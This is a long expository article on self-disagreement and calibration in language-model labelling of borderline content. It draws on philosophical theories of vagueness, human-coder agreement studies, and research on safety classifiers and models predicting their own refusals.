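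The three coders' agreement depended heavily on the concept. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

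The 13 models were about three times as likely to disagree with each other about a text that divided the three human coders as about one on which the coders were unanimous. Nakamura and colleagues measured this disagreement with the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of models that said yes. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the result averaged 0.250 on texts that divided the coders and 0.075 on texts where they were unanimous. In the other tasks, the averages were 0.239 and 0.085.

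In one such text, from a speech to the United Nations about the Maldives, the speaker called climate change a threat to "the very survival of our people". Under the codebook, a text counts as climate security if it describes climate change as a security issue, and a threat to a country's existence is a borderline case if the text doesn't describe it that way. Readers who know what the speaker said could still disagree about whether survival is a matter of security.

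The 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half of these were the texts that had divided the models most, and half were those that had divided them least. The workers disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the models and on those that divided the three coders. Overall, the workers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Five specialists each labelled 20 texts on either climate security or fiscal policy. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models agreed least, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

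These results support the idea that models and people find many of the same texts difficult. They also make it risky to treat every departure from a human label as the model's error. The researchers attribute the shared difficulty to ambiguity in the texts and codebooks, and clarifying one vague codebook brought people and most of the recent models closer together. But a few texts were hard because they broke off abruptly or contained garbled characters, and the coders disagreed more about longer texts.

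The overlap is also far from complete. About 45% of all disagreement between models was on texts where the three coders were unanimous. The models disagreed less often on these texts, but there were about 1,000 of them out of 1,400. Some were probably borderline too, since three people can agree by chance. If each coder had an 80% chance of saying yes to a text, all three would agree 52% of the time.

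### From disagreement across models to disagreement within one

The main comparison measures disagreement between models, which is like disagreement between people. Thirteen models with slightly different thresholds would disagree about borderline texts even if each gave the same verdict every time. The comparison therefore can't show that a single model changes its verdict on the texts people disagree about.

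In a separate test, Nakamura and colleagues had each of the seven open models in their panel label every text ten times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed at least once.

| Model | Coders agreed | Coders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
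| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-OSS, Llama and the larger Qwen model changed their labels much more often on texts that people disagreed about. For the other four models, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Both Gemma models and the smaller Qwen rarely changed a label, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Mistral changed its labels fairly often, but not mainly on the texts that people disagreed about.

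The pattern was more consistent when the researchers varied the prompt. They ran the same seven models with 64 versions of the instructions, which included or left out six components, such as the definition of the concept and the rules for applying it. For every model except Mistral, labels varied more across versions on texts that divided the coders. But leaving out the definition may change the question the models are answering. Repeating the test with paraphrases that keep every component would show more clearly whether models disagree with themselves on the texts that divide people.

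## Is it a mistake to give the same borderline case different verdicts?

People and models both change their verdicts on borderline cases, but that doesn't tell us whether they are wrong to do so. Suppose a model calls the seventh scene on the film ladder "explicit" on Monday and "not explicit" on Tuesday, although the scene, the question and the model are the same. If the scene were a clear case, one of the two verdicts would have to be a mistake. Since it is borderline, whether the model made a mistake depends on what makes a verdict correct, if anything does, and philosophers have several incompatible theories about that.

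### A hidden line

Epistemicists, most famously the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think every vague word has a sharp threshold that nobody can locate. If they are right, the seventh scene is either explicit or not, and one of the model's verdicts is false.

It is hard to believe that "the scene is explicit" is either true or false when the scene is a borderline case, but denying it leads to a contradiction. Suppose the sentence is neither true nor false. If the scene were explicit, the sentence would be true, so the scene isn't explicit. But if the scene isn't explicit, the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition.

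In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier answer a version of this argument on behalf of people who believe in a gap between true and false. "Not explicit" can mean that it is false to call a scene explicit, or only that it is not true, which also covers scenes in the gap. The contradiction arises only if the argument uses "not" in one sense and then the other.

Epistemicists also have to explain what could put the line in one place rather than another. Wright illustrates the problem with a parable in *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following*. A group of Priests know that a certain phrase means "more than six feet tall", but they teach the Acolytes to apply it only by eye. The Priests die out, and the Acolytes keep using the phrase, hesitating over people close to six feet. If epistemicism is true, we are like the Acolytes when we use words like "bald", except that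 no Priests ever fixed where the line falls.

Williamson says we can't tell exactly where the line falls because any estimate has a margin of error. Wright objects that this doesn't explain why we can't even identify the principle that fixes the line, as height in feet does for the Acolytes. Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on how everyone uses it, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. That would explain our ignorance, but it gives little reason to think that usage picks out exactly one line.

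If epistemicism is true, a model that gives the same case different verdicts must be wrong at least once, but it would not become more accurate just by being consistent. If we have no idea which side of the line the seventh scene is on, a model that always answers "explicit" is equally likely to be right every time or wrong every time. A model that answers at random is right about half the time, so the expected number of errors is the same.

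### Many possible lines

Kit Fine's 1975 theory, supervaluationism, holds that usage limits where a vague word's boundary can fall but doesn't fix it exactly. A sharpening makes the word precise while keeping everything usage has settled. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. Alxatib and Pelletier give an example in which "tall" has three sharpenings, with cut-offs at 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall on all three and a man of 170 cm on none. A man of 179 cm is tall only on the first, so it is neither true nor false that he is tall.

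The theory preserves the connections between borderline cases. If Jim is taller than Eric, then Jim is tall if Eric is, and this is true on every sharpening even if both men are borderline. But every sharpening also draws a line somewhere, so it is true that some rung on the ladder is the last one that isn't explicit, although this isn't true of any particular rung.

Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, finds this unsatisfying. People who accept that there is such a rung expect the question "which one?" to have an answer. Graff asks why a theory should give that intuition less weight than the one about Jim and Eric. Fine seems to think that no theory can fit every intuition and that we can only hope for the best overall fit.

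For a supervaluationist, each of the model's verdicts on the seventh scene is true on some sharpenings, and neither is true outright. The theory is more useful for judging several verdicts together. Calling the seventh scene explicit and the eighth not explicit is wrong on every sharpening, even if either verdict alone would be defensible. Separate calls can produce such pairs by chance. If a model followed the response curve described earlier, with its threshold on the seventh rung and a steepness of 2, then in about 15% of passes through the ladder it would call one scene explicit and a higher one not explicit. An operator could detect these mistakes without knowing where the line belongs.

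A less popular theory, subvaluationism, uses the same sharpenings but counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one of them. The man of 179 cm is then both tall and not tall, and both of the model's verdicts are true. Both are also false, so the theory does little to vindicate the model.

### Partly true sentences

On a degree theory, "the scene is explicit" can be half true. The theory offers an explanation of the heap paradox, in which taking away one grain lowers the degree of truth of "this is a heap" so slightly that each step looks true, although the small losses add up. Graff objects that without an account of what degrees of truth are, we have no reason to expect people to mistake a nearly true sentence for a fully true one.

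Degree theories do at least make testable predictions. Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, recruited 295 people to rate how well an adjective such as "tall" applied to each of eight items, and then to rate sentences such as "All of the students are tall". They compared three fuzzy logics, which are rules for combining degrees of truth. Suppose student A is tall to degree 0.8 and student B to degree 0.6. For "A and B are tall", Gödel logic takes the lower number, 0.6. Product logic multiplies the two to get 0.48, and Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1 to get 0.4. Gödel logic best predicted people's ratings of the borderline sentences.

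However, this result doesn't favour degrees of truth over a hidden threshold. Cremers and Kalvelyte also prove that, for the sentences they tested, Gödel logic makes the same predictions as a probabilistic version of epistemicism. On that version, 0.8 is the probability that student A is above the threshold. Both students are above it exactly when the shorter one is, so the probability for the pair is again 0.6.

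Sentences with two unrelated adjectives could help distinguish the theories. In *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, Wright imagines a metal cube on the border between red and orange and also between warm and hot. If there are two independent hidden lines and the cube has an even chance of being on either side of each, the probability that it is both orange and warm is 0.25. Gödel logic gives "orange and warm" a truth value of 0.5. Wright doubts that people would be any more reluctant to accept "orange and warm" than to accept either word alone. If he is right, Gödel logic fits better, but his hunch needs to be tested by experiment.

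If sentences can be partly true, a yes-or-no answer loses information by rounding. For a scene that is explicit to degree 0.7, "explicit" is closer to the truth, so a model that has to choose should give that answer every time. The two verdicts are equally good only for scenes close to 0.5. A degree theorist would prefer the model to report the degree, and would excuse self-disagreement only near 0.5, though models may show it over a wider range.

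### Counting the answers

Borel, who thought yes-or-no questions about heaps were badly put, proposed using probability instead. Égré illustrates this with a curve for "tall", in which the threshold varies around an average of 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On this curve, the probability of calling a man tall is 50% at 180 cm, 84% at 185 cm and 16% at 175 cm. On this view, the result to report is the share of yes answers, and there is no further question of whether the man of 180 cm is really tall.

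One person's answers may also vary. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a 1902 definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, traced vagueness to cases where "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". If a speaker's habits are indeterminate, we should expect that speaker's answers to vary.

A probabilistic account has the advantage of explaining how vague words can be informative. Égré points out that hearing that Safia is tall makes greater heights more likely, even though it doesn't rule out any particular height.

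On this view, the model's two verdicts are like two draws from a distribution, and neither is a mistake by itself. But the model can still give a verdict too often or too rarely. If 80% of people call the seventh scene explicit and the model does so on half its runs, it uses the word differently from them, even though some people would agree with each answer. If the model called the scene explicit on every run, anyone who took its repeated answers as an estimate of how people use the word would overestimate how many people call the scene explicit.

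The main difficulty is deciding whose answers to count. People of 16 and 50 apply "old" differently, so the share who call someone old depends on the mix of speakers. The share of a model's answers that call a scene explicit also depends on the model's temperature, but changing the temperature doesn't make the scene more explicit. A defender of the statistical view can fix the population and the settings in advance, but then the share describes usage only under those conditions. The share also doesn't determine which label a moderator should put on a particular post, although Borel could reply that the moderator's question is badly put.

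### Permission to go either way

Wright starts instead from how people treat each other's verdicts. Williamson invented the word "dommal", which applies to all dogs and fails to apply to anything that isn't a mammal, and left the rest undefined. Cats fall in this gap, so someone who calls a cat a dommal has misunderstood the word. If "bald" had a gap of this kind, competent speakers would give no verdict on borderline cases. Wright observes that they instead give weak opinions that conflict with other people's and with their own at other times, and that nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand the word.

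Wright concludes that a sincere verdict on a borderline case is always permissible. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer holds that no such verdict can be knowledge, which makes the permission look odd, since people shouldn't normally assert what they know they can't know. Wright replies that if we knew Schiffer was right, our habit of giving these verdicts would be "a kind of cognitive incontinence". He prefers to leave open whether the verdicts can be knowledge. This protects the permission, but it means we can't tell from the permission whether either verdict is true.

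Wright also imagines Hugh, who is certain of all his opinions. When Hugh changes his mind about a borderline case, he says his previous verdict was completely wrong. Wright thinks it would be an overreaction to conclude that Hugh doesn't understand the word. The same goes for a model that labels the seventh scene with great confidence on both days. It may be overconfident, but that is a different fault from being incompetent with the word "explicit".

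Graff describes limits on this freedom, beginning with the speaker's purpose. A casting agent looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, might turn an actor away as "not bald", then call the same actor bald the next day when casting Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little. Both statements can be true. Similarly, a film scene could be explicit for a children's channel but not for a late-night one. But a difference in purpose can't justify the model's different verdicts on Monday and Tuesday if the prompt gave the same purpose both times.

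Speakers have some freedom even when the purpose is fixed. In another of Graff's examples, someone wants to point out two suspicious men in an airport, both a little over 5 feet 11 inches. When a companion asks whether they are tall, either "yes" or "no" may be acceptable. But if the men are obviously almost the same height, the speaker can't call one tall and the other not. Graff thinks that comparing two similar things forces us to treat them alike, so the boundary can never fall between the things we are comparing. That would explain why every step in the heap argument seems true when we examine it.

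Graff explains why a word's boundary can move when somebody pays attention to it by arguing that our purposes are vague too. If Smith wants enough ground coffee to make a drink and wake up, one grain can't make the difference between enough and not enough. If he wants to tip a finely balanced scale, one grain can make that difference, and the puzzle disappears. This explanation works well for coffee, but it is less clear that it works for a content rule, where the operator's purpose may include having a definite cut-off.

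Carter, in *Keeping Vague Score*, uses fifty cards arranged from dark to light to explain how earlier verdicts limit later ones. On a ladder of scenes with very small steps, the same rules would let a speaker call the seventh scene either explicit or not explicit if nobody had yet said anything about the middle rungs. A speaker who had already called the sixth explicit would have to call the seventh explicit too. A speaker who had called the eighth explicit could decline to judge the seventh, but couldn't say it was not explicit, because the difference between the two scenes is too small.

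A speaker who has to answer yes or no for every scene in the series can't follow these rules throughout, because at some point the verdict has to change between two almost identical scenes. Carter suggests that the speaker may then be breaking a rule because the options are artificially narrow, or may be withdrawing some earlier verdicts without saying so. Withdrawal would help explain an effect that the philosopher Diana Raffman discusses, in which the point where people's verdicts change depends on which direction they go through a series. It would also be a good reason to offer a third label, such as "undecided", to a model that judges many similar scenes in one conversation.

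### Do separate calls fall within the permission?

Carter's limits come from what the speakers have already settled in a conversation. Two separate calls to a model share no conversation, so the verdict in one doesn't limit the verdict in the other. If the permissive view is right, the model may give either verdict each time. Within one conversation, it would need to withdraw its first verdict before giving a different one.

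Carter points out that people can forget how they classified a card and still be subject to the rule that follows from that classification. That seems right for a very long conversation whose beginning the model can no longer read. But in a new call, the model has no earlier conversation to forget, and it is closer to a speaker who meets the question for the first time.

A stronger objection is that the model may not be the only speaker. If a platform publishes the model's labels as its own decisions, users are dealing with one organisation with a continuing record. Yesterday's verdict is in the moderation log, whether or not the model can see it. The permission to give different verdicts seems to cover a researcher who runs the same scene ten times as a test, since nobody relies on one run when interpreting the next. It is much harder to extend to a platform that gives two users opposite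 decisions about the same post.

Wright's permission also applies only to sincere verdicts from competent judges, and it is debatable whether a model can be sincere. Even if it can't, neither label for a borderline scene is evidence that the model misunderstands the word, because a competent person could have given either. But no permissive theory would excuse changing the verdict on a clear case. In Weng and colleagues' tests of safety judges, some of the verdicts that changed under rewording were on clear records.

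### "Tall and not tall"

A person who wavers might be switching between standards, or might think that the scene both is and isn't explicit. Ripley used the experiment with circles and squares to compare such explanations. Of the 149 students, 76 agreed most with the contradictory sentence for one or more pairs in the middle of the series and less towards both ends. Only 24 gave every pair the same rating, and 14 of those gave the lowest rating throughout, as one would expect from people who reject all contradictions.

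On the usual version of degree theory, a contradiction can be at most half true, so agreement should peak near 4, the midpoint of the scale. But students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common highest rating was 7, or full agreement. A degree theorist would have to explain why so many people fully agreed with a contradiction. The highest average for any one pair was 4.1, which seems to fit the theory, but it was this low because students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline.

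Epistemicists and supervaluationists would most naturally say that the students were mistaken. Ripley replies that existing accounts of such mistakes predict different mistakes from the ones the students made. According to those accounts, competent speakers wrongly believe that small differences never matter, which would lead them to give every pair the same rating.

The students agreed about as much with the short form, which uses "near" only once, and this is evidence against the idea that they changed what they meant by the word partway through the sentence. Ripley compares this with "you", which can refer to two people in "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you" but only one in "Mona sees you, and Louie does too". The students could still have judged the two halves of the sentence one after the other and changed their standard in between, which would also explain the result.

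The remaining possibility is that the students were right, and a borderline circle really is both near and not near. Ripley defends this view elsewhere. Anyone who holds it has to explain why average peak agreement was only 5.3 if the contradiction was true and people could see the circle for themselves. Ripley thinks these last two explanations fit the results best, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are inconstant about borderline cases or accept a contradiction.

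Alxatib and Pelletier found a similar tolerance for contradictions when they showed 76 students a picture of a police line-up. For a man of 5 feet 11 inches, 46% of students said "he is tall" was true and 45% said it was false, while 25% said "he is not tall" was true and 67% said it was false. Since 45% and 67% add up to 112%, at least 12% must have answered "false" to both sentences. Yet students were also willing to call "tall and not tall" true. Fewer than 10% chose "can't tell" for either of the simple sentences. This is some evidence against the idea that people see borderline cases as questions with unknown answers, although an epistemicist can reply that people can be ignorant without realising it.

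In an earlier paper, Égré shows how people could agree that someone is "tall and not tall" without any contradiction being true. In this model, people perceive heights with some noise and apply a criterion that they can shift. The noise and the shifts in criterion would also make a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so both behaviours may have the same source.

These results suggest caution in testing models, because a model that answers "no" to both "Is the scene explicit?" and "Is the scene not explicit?" may be doing what some of the students did with the man in the line-up. The questions are worth repeating with "both" and "neither" as options. If the model consistently chose "both" when it could but alternated between "yes" and "no" when it couldn't, the alternation would reflect the forced choice more than a change of mind.

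### Treating like cases alike

Even if either verdict is permissible, fairness may be a separate reason to give the same one each time. A censor who passes one director's scene and cuts an identical scene from another director's film has treated them unequally, whatever the right theory of vagueness is. This reason doesn't apply to someone who changes their mind about a film while chatting with friends, because that wrongs nobody.

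Courts face this problem constantly. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that they can't always both give effect to the law and decide like cases alike. His main example is a British statute on raves, which applies when loud music is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. He imagines a million organisers in court at once, each of whom held the same concert at a very slightly lower volume than the one before. The concerts range from one that tormented the whole of Shropshire to one that consisted of "Greensleeves" played on a Walkman.

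The court must convict the first organiser, who tormented Shropshire, and acquit the last, the man with the Walkman. Somewhere in between, it has to convict one organiser and acquit the next, though the two did practically the same thing. If it treated every neighbouring pair alike, it would have to convict everyone or acquit everyone, and either result would be plainly contrary to the law.

The judge in the example is Hercules, an ideal judge of unlimited ability whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin invented. Dworkin argued that judges can look beyond the words of a statute to things such as its purpose and the principles behind the rest of the law, and that these nearly always yield one right answer. Endicott replies that principles such as protecting liberty are vague too. Hercules could pick a precise measure, such as the share of residents whose adrenalin rises by a certain amount,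 but a tiny difference in that share wouldn't justify convicting one defendant and acquitting another.

Dworkin also suggested that the court's duty to reach a decision counts against the law being indeterminate. But as Endicott points out, the court can fulfil that duty by deciding either way. Graded penalties don't solve the problem either, because there may be no exactly right sum for a given amount of distress. Endicott's argument assumes that epistemicism is false. If epistemicism were true, a hidden line would give the law an answer for every concert, but the judge still could not find out which concert was the quietest rave.

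This argument doesn't excuse a model that gives different verdicts on the same item. Endicott's dilemma concerns slightly different cases, where any court has to give different verdicts in some cases that are very similar. It is easier to treat identical cases alike. A court could convict everyone who played at a given volume, and a platform could give every copy of a photo the same label, without having to call a harmless photo "porn".

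A random verdict treats users alike in that each has the same chance of getting the label. A lottery can be fair when there isn't enough of something for everyone, but labels aren't scarce, and the platform could give both users the same one without harming either.

Giving borderline cases consistent verdicts often requires someone to stipulate a line. Endicott gives the example of a by-law that requires cyclists to use lights "after dark". A magistrate might read this as meaning the precise times when cars must use theirs. Similarly, a platform could save its first verdict on a photo and apply it to every later copy. It would then treat identical photos consistently, but the first verdict might have been nearly random, so the consistency would not be evidence that the verdict was correct.

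Endicott thinks courts have a duty to resolve disputes even when the law doesn't determine the answer. If a platform has a similar duty, reusing a saved verdict fulfils it better than running the model again each time, because a dispute isn't resolved if the user can get a different answer by posting the photo again.

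## Does self-disagreement show that a model is miscalibrated?

To see how researchers measure calibration, suppose a model labels 100 posts "harmful" and gives each label a probability of 0.9. If 90 of the labels are right, the model is calibrated on those posts. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 0.2. Researchers usually summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group items by the model's confidence, find the gap in each group and take a weighted average:

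$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|$$

Here n_g is the number of items in group g and N is the total number of items.

A calibrated model can disagree with itself even on questions with right answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) measures a model's confidence by asking it each factual question 100 times and counting how often its most frequent answer appears. It then compares that frequency with how often the answer is right. If a model is calibrated, for example, the top answers it gives on 60 of 100 runs are right 60% of the time. A model that gives the same answer on all 100 runs is overconfident if such answers are often wrong.

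The comparison only works if the question has a right answer. The year a bridge opened is on record, but the seventh scene on the film ladder may be neither explicit nor not explicit.

### What should the probability match?

If a model calls a post "harmful" with probability 0.6, one could compare that probability with an official label (such as a platform's ruling or the majority vote of its annotators), with the share of people who would call the post harmful, or with how often the model itself will call it harmful in future. An epistemicist would add the hidden truth about whether the post is harmful, but nobody could check a model against that. The official label and people's opinions nearly always agree on clear cases, but they can't on borderline ones, because a label is a yes or a no and people are divided.

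*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) showed that treating the majority vote as the correct label can penalise a model for accurately predicting how people's judgements split. Suppose that 75% of people call each of 100 posts harmful, and a model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.75 every time. Scored against the majority label, the model is right on all 100 posts but only 0.75 confident, so it has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 and looks badly underconfident.

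The researchers demonstrated the problem with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They built an "oracle" whose probability for each label was the share of people who chose it. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an older language model they had trained for the task, even though RoBERTa matched the majority label only 74% of the time.

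Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model with people on each item separately. With two labels, their main measure is |p − m|, where p is the model's probability of answering yes and m is the share of people who answer yes. The oracle's average distance from the votes was zero by construction, and RoBERTa's was 0.26. They then tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's scores by a single number to make its probabilities less extreme. This reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only to 0.22.

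Correcting a model against majority labels can move its confidence further from people's judgments. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against labels drawn from the annotators' split from 6.26% to 9.64%. It pushed the model's confidence on the divided items towards 1 because their majority label never varied. This can be fixed without collecting the full split, since fitting the correction to one randomly chosen annotation per item worked just as well.

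The split isn't a perfect target either. Baan and colleagues point out that it describes one population, which may contain groups with different views.

### Three models

Suppose raters split evenly on whether each of 100 posts is harmful. Model A says "harmful" half the time on each post, and Model B says it every time. Model C judges a different 100 posts, which every rater calls harmful, but it says "harmful" only half the time.

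| Model | Share of raters who say yes | Probability that the model says yes | Chance that two runs differ | Distance from raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Models A and C disagree with themselves equally often, but of the two, only C is miscalibrated against the split among human raters. Model B never changes its verdict, yet it is as far from that split as C. Self-disagreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of miscalibration.

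Whether a model is calibrated depends on the target. If the platform rules that all 100 divided posts are harmful, Model B is perfectly calibrated against the official labels and Model A is underconfident by 0.5. All three models could be calibrated against their own behaviour if Models A and C predicted that they would answer "harmful" on half of their runs and Model B predicted that it always would.

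ECE can also miss a model like C. Suppose all the raters call 50 posts harmful and another 50 harmless, and the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.5 on every post. Its confidence is 0.5 and its preferred label is right half the time, so its ECE is zero, even though it disagrees with itself on 100 clear cases. The item-by-item measure would show a difference of 0.5 between the model and the raters on every post.

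When a model matches the human split (p = m), two runs of it differ exactly as often as two randomly chosen people do. The 1978 experiment on categories suggests that people disagree with each other more than with themselves, so such a model would also waver more than most people do. A model that behaves like a single sensible person is therefore unlikely to match the population too.

An operator can stop Model A's flips by applying a fixed threshold to its probability, as Bluesky does with image scores. With a threshold of 0.4, all 100 posts get the label "harmful" on every run. The published labels are then identical to Model B's, but Model A's probability is still 0.5 and still matches the raters.

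Reducing a model's probabilities to a single label discards information. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label on news sentences and online comments that several people had labelled. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the probabilities were closer to people's votes than the single most likely label was. A platform that stores only the label can't later identify which posts were close calls.

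### Official labels

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general language models with four guard models, which are built specifically to detect unsafe content. The test combined about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks, which labeled roughly half of the items harmful. Each model had to flag each item or leave it alone, and Hu took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the two answers.

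All six general models were overconfident. On average, they gave their verdicts a probability of 94% but were right only 74% of the time. Yet, like Model B's, their verdicts hardly changed between runs. Hu always took the more likely answer, and repeating part of the test with three random seeds left the error rates almost the same.

The answers would have been fairly steady even with sampling. If a model's confidence averages 94%, two runs at temperature 1 can differ on at most about 11% of items. If its confidence averaged 74%, matching its accuracy, they could differ on up to 38%.

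Temperature scaling reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0 without changing any verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best correction divided the gap between the two labels' scores by 9, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.62. If the model sampled its verdicts from the corrected probabilities, two runs on an item like this would differ 47% of the time instead of 2%. Better calibration therefore makes an overconfident model disagree with itself more often, unless the operator always takes the likelier label.

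Low calibration error does not guarantee consistency either. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, which used the original wording of the questions. On a benchmark of moral and immoral everyday actions, it flagged only 3% of the acceptable actions under that wording. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it flagged 73% of them, even though the swap doesn't change the meaning of the question.

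The guard models were better calibrated on average. On the six benchmarks Hu used to compare the two types, the general models' mean ECE was 0.205, while the guards' ranged from 0.076 to 0.178. Some guards had been trained on data that overlapped with the test data, but their average was still 0.13 without those benchmarks. But accuracy doesn't reliably indicate which guards are well calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces.

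Some of this miscalibration may come from a difference in policy. ShieldGemma, the guard with the highest ECE, missed half of the harmful items, but its own policy covers only four types of harm, so it may have been confident, and correct, that an item did not break that policy. A model could also look miscalibrated because a benchmark's official labels are wrong or debatable. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On Aegis, the two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91) but less well with the official labels (0.68 and 0.61), though 25 items provide only weak evidence.

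The test also provides little evidence about borderline cases. ToxiGen is a set of statements about social groups that people had rated from 1 to 5 for toxicity, and Hu left out every statement with the middle score. This makes sense when measuring accuracy, but it removes the items on which the official label and people's opinions are most likely to differ.

### The split among people

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how people will disagree when they detect hate speech, identify emotions in online comments or choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The researchers compared ordinary chat models, with and without written reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which were trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

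On the items that divided people most, the R1 models made better predictions than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning itself did not seem to be the problem, because prompting the ordinary models to reason before answering improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. In a sample of outputs that the researchers read, the R1 models' reasoning usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models' reasoning took account of people's different backgrounds.

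None of the models did very well on these items. The test included only items on which between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority, so a guess of 50% for every item would have been wrong by at most 0.17. Without worked examples in the prompt, the ordinary models' average error with reasoning was between 0.19 and 0.24, depending on the dataset, and the R1 models' was between 0.22 and 0.26. However, guessing 50% every time relies on knowing that the items were contested, which the models failed to detect.

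Ni and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a model's estimate. They either asked it directly what share of annotators would say yes, or ran it ten times and counted its answers. The direct question gave a closer match to the human split in over 90% of comparisons. This may not mean that a model's flips are a poor guide to human disagreement, because the ten runs used a different question, which asked for the label that people would most likely give. A model that estimated that 60% of people would say yes should answer yes to that question on all ten runs, so its steady answers would not show that it had failed to account for the other 40%.

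The researchers call calibration and the prediction of disagreement "orthogonal abilities". They use "calibration" to mean how well a model's confidence matches a correct label. In their example, people split 60 to 40 on an item, and a model is certain of the majority's label. The model has no calibration error on that item, but its certainty hides the disagreement.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests flips more directly, because its prompts did not mention what other people would say. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, ten times at each of four temperatures. The paper compares the spread of each model's labels with the spread of labels from the three to five people who had judged each comment.

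The split in the four models' labels differed from the split among human annotators by 0.45 to 0.59, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A version of RoBERTa trained on human labels from the same collection scored 0.30. The four models' labels varied only slightly more on comments that divided people. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. This is evidence of miscalibration against the human split, although even a perfect model would not have scored zero with so few annotators per comment.

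Even on comments whose annotators all agreed, the models scored between 0.31 and 0.56, while RoBERTa scored 0.10. Some of the mismatch is therefore closer to Model C's problem than to Model B's. However, a model can also miss the human label by choosing the same wrong emotion every time. For example, three of the four models used "disapproval" far more often than people did.

Raising the temperature made all four models' labels more varied and brought them closer to people's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference fell from 0.64 at temperature 0 to 0.57 at temperature 1. More self-disagreement again went with better calibration, but the improvement was small because randomness can't correct a preference for the wrong emotion. Corrections fitted to human labels reduced the difference by up to 14%. Small corrections may work better on other tasks. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports that a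 correction with twelve parameters recovered most of the spread in people's ratings of how severe cyberbullying was.

Model B's problem can also affect many models at once. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), human examiners and language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. On three answers where the grading rules gave no guidance, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. None of the 26 models adopted the minority reading, so someone who saw only their grades would have no reason to think the examiners had disagreed about those answers.

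### Predicting one's own refusals

A model could be calibrated to its own behaviour even if its answers matched neither people's judgements nor an official label. Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests, ranging from safe to clearly harmful, each worded three ways. For each wording, a model predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then answered the request in a new conversation.

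Gondil counted a request as a boundary case if the model refused some wordings and complied with others. The accuracy figures in the table cover all requests.

| Model | Correct predictions | ECE | Boundary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | 95.7% and 93.0% | 0.017 and 0.048 | 32–38 each |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 18 |

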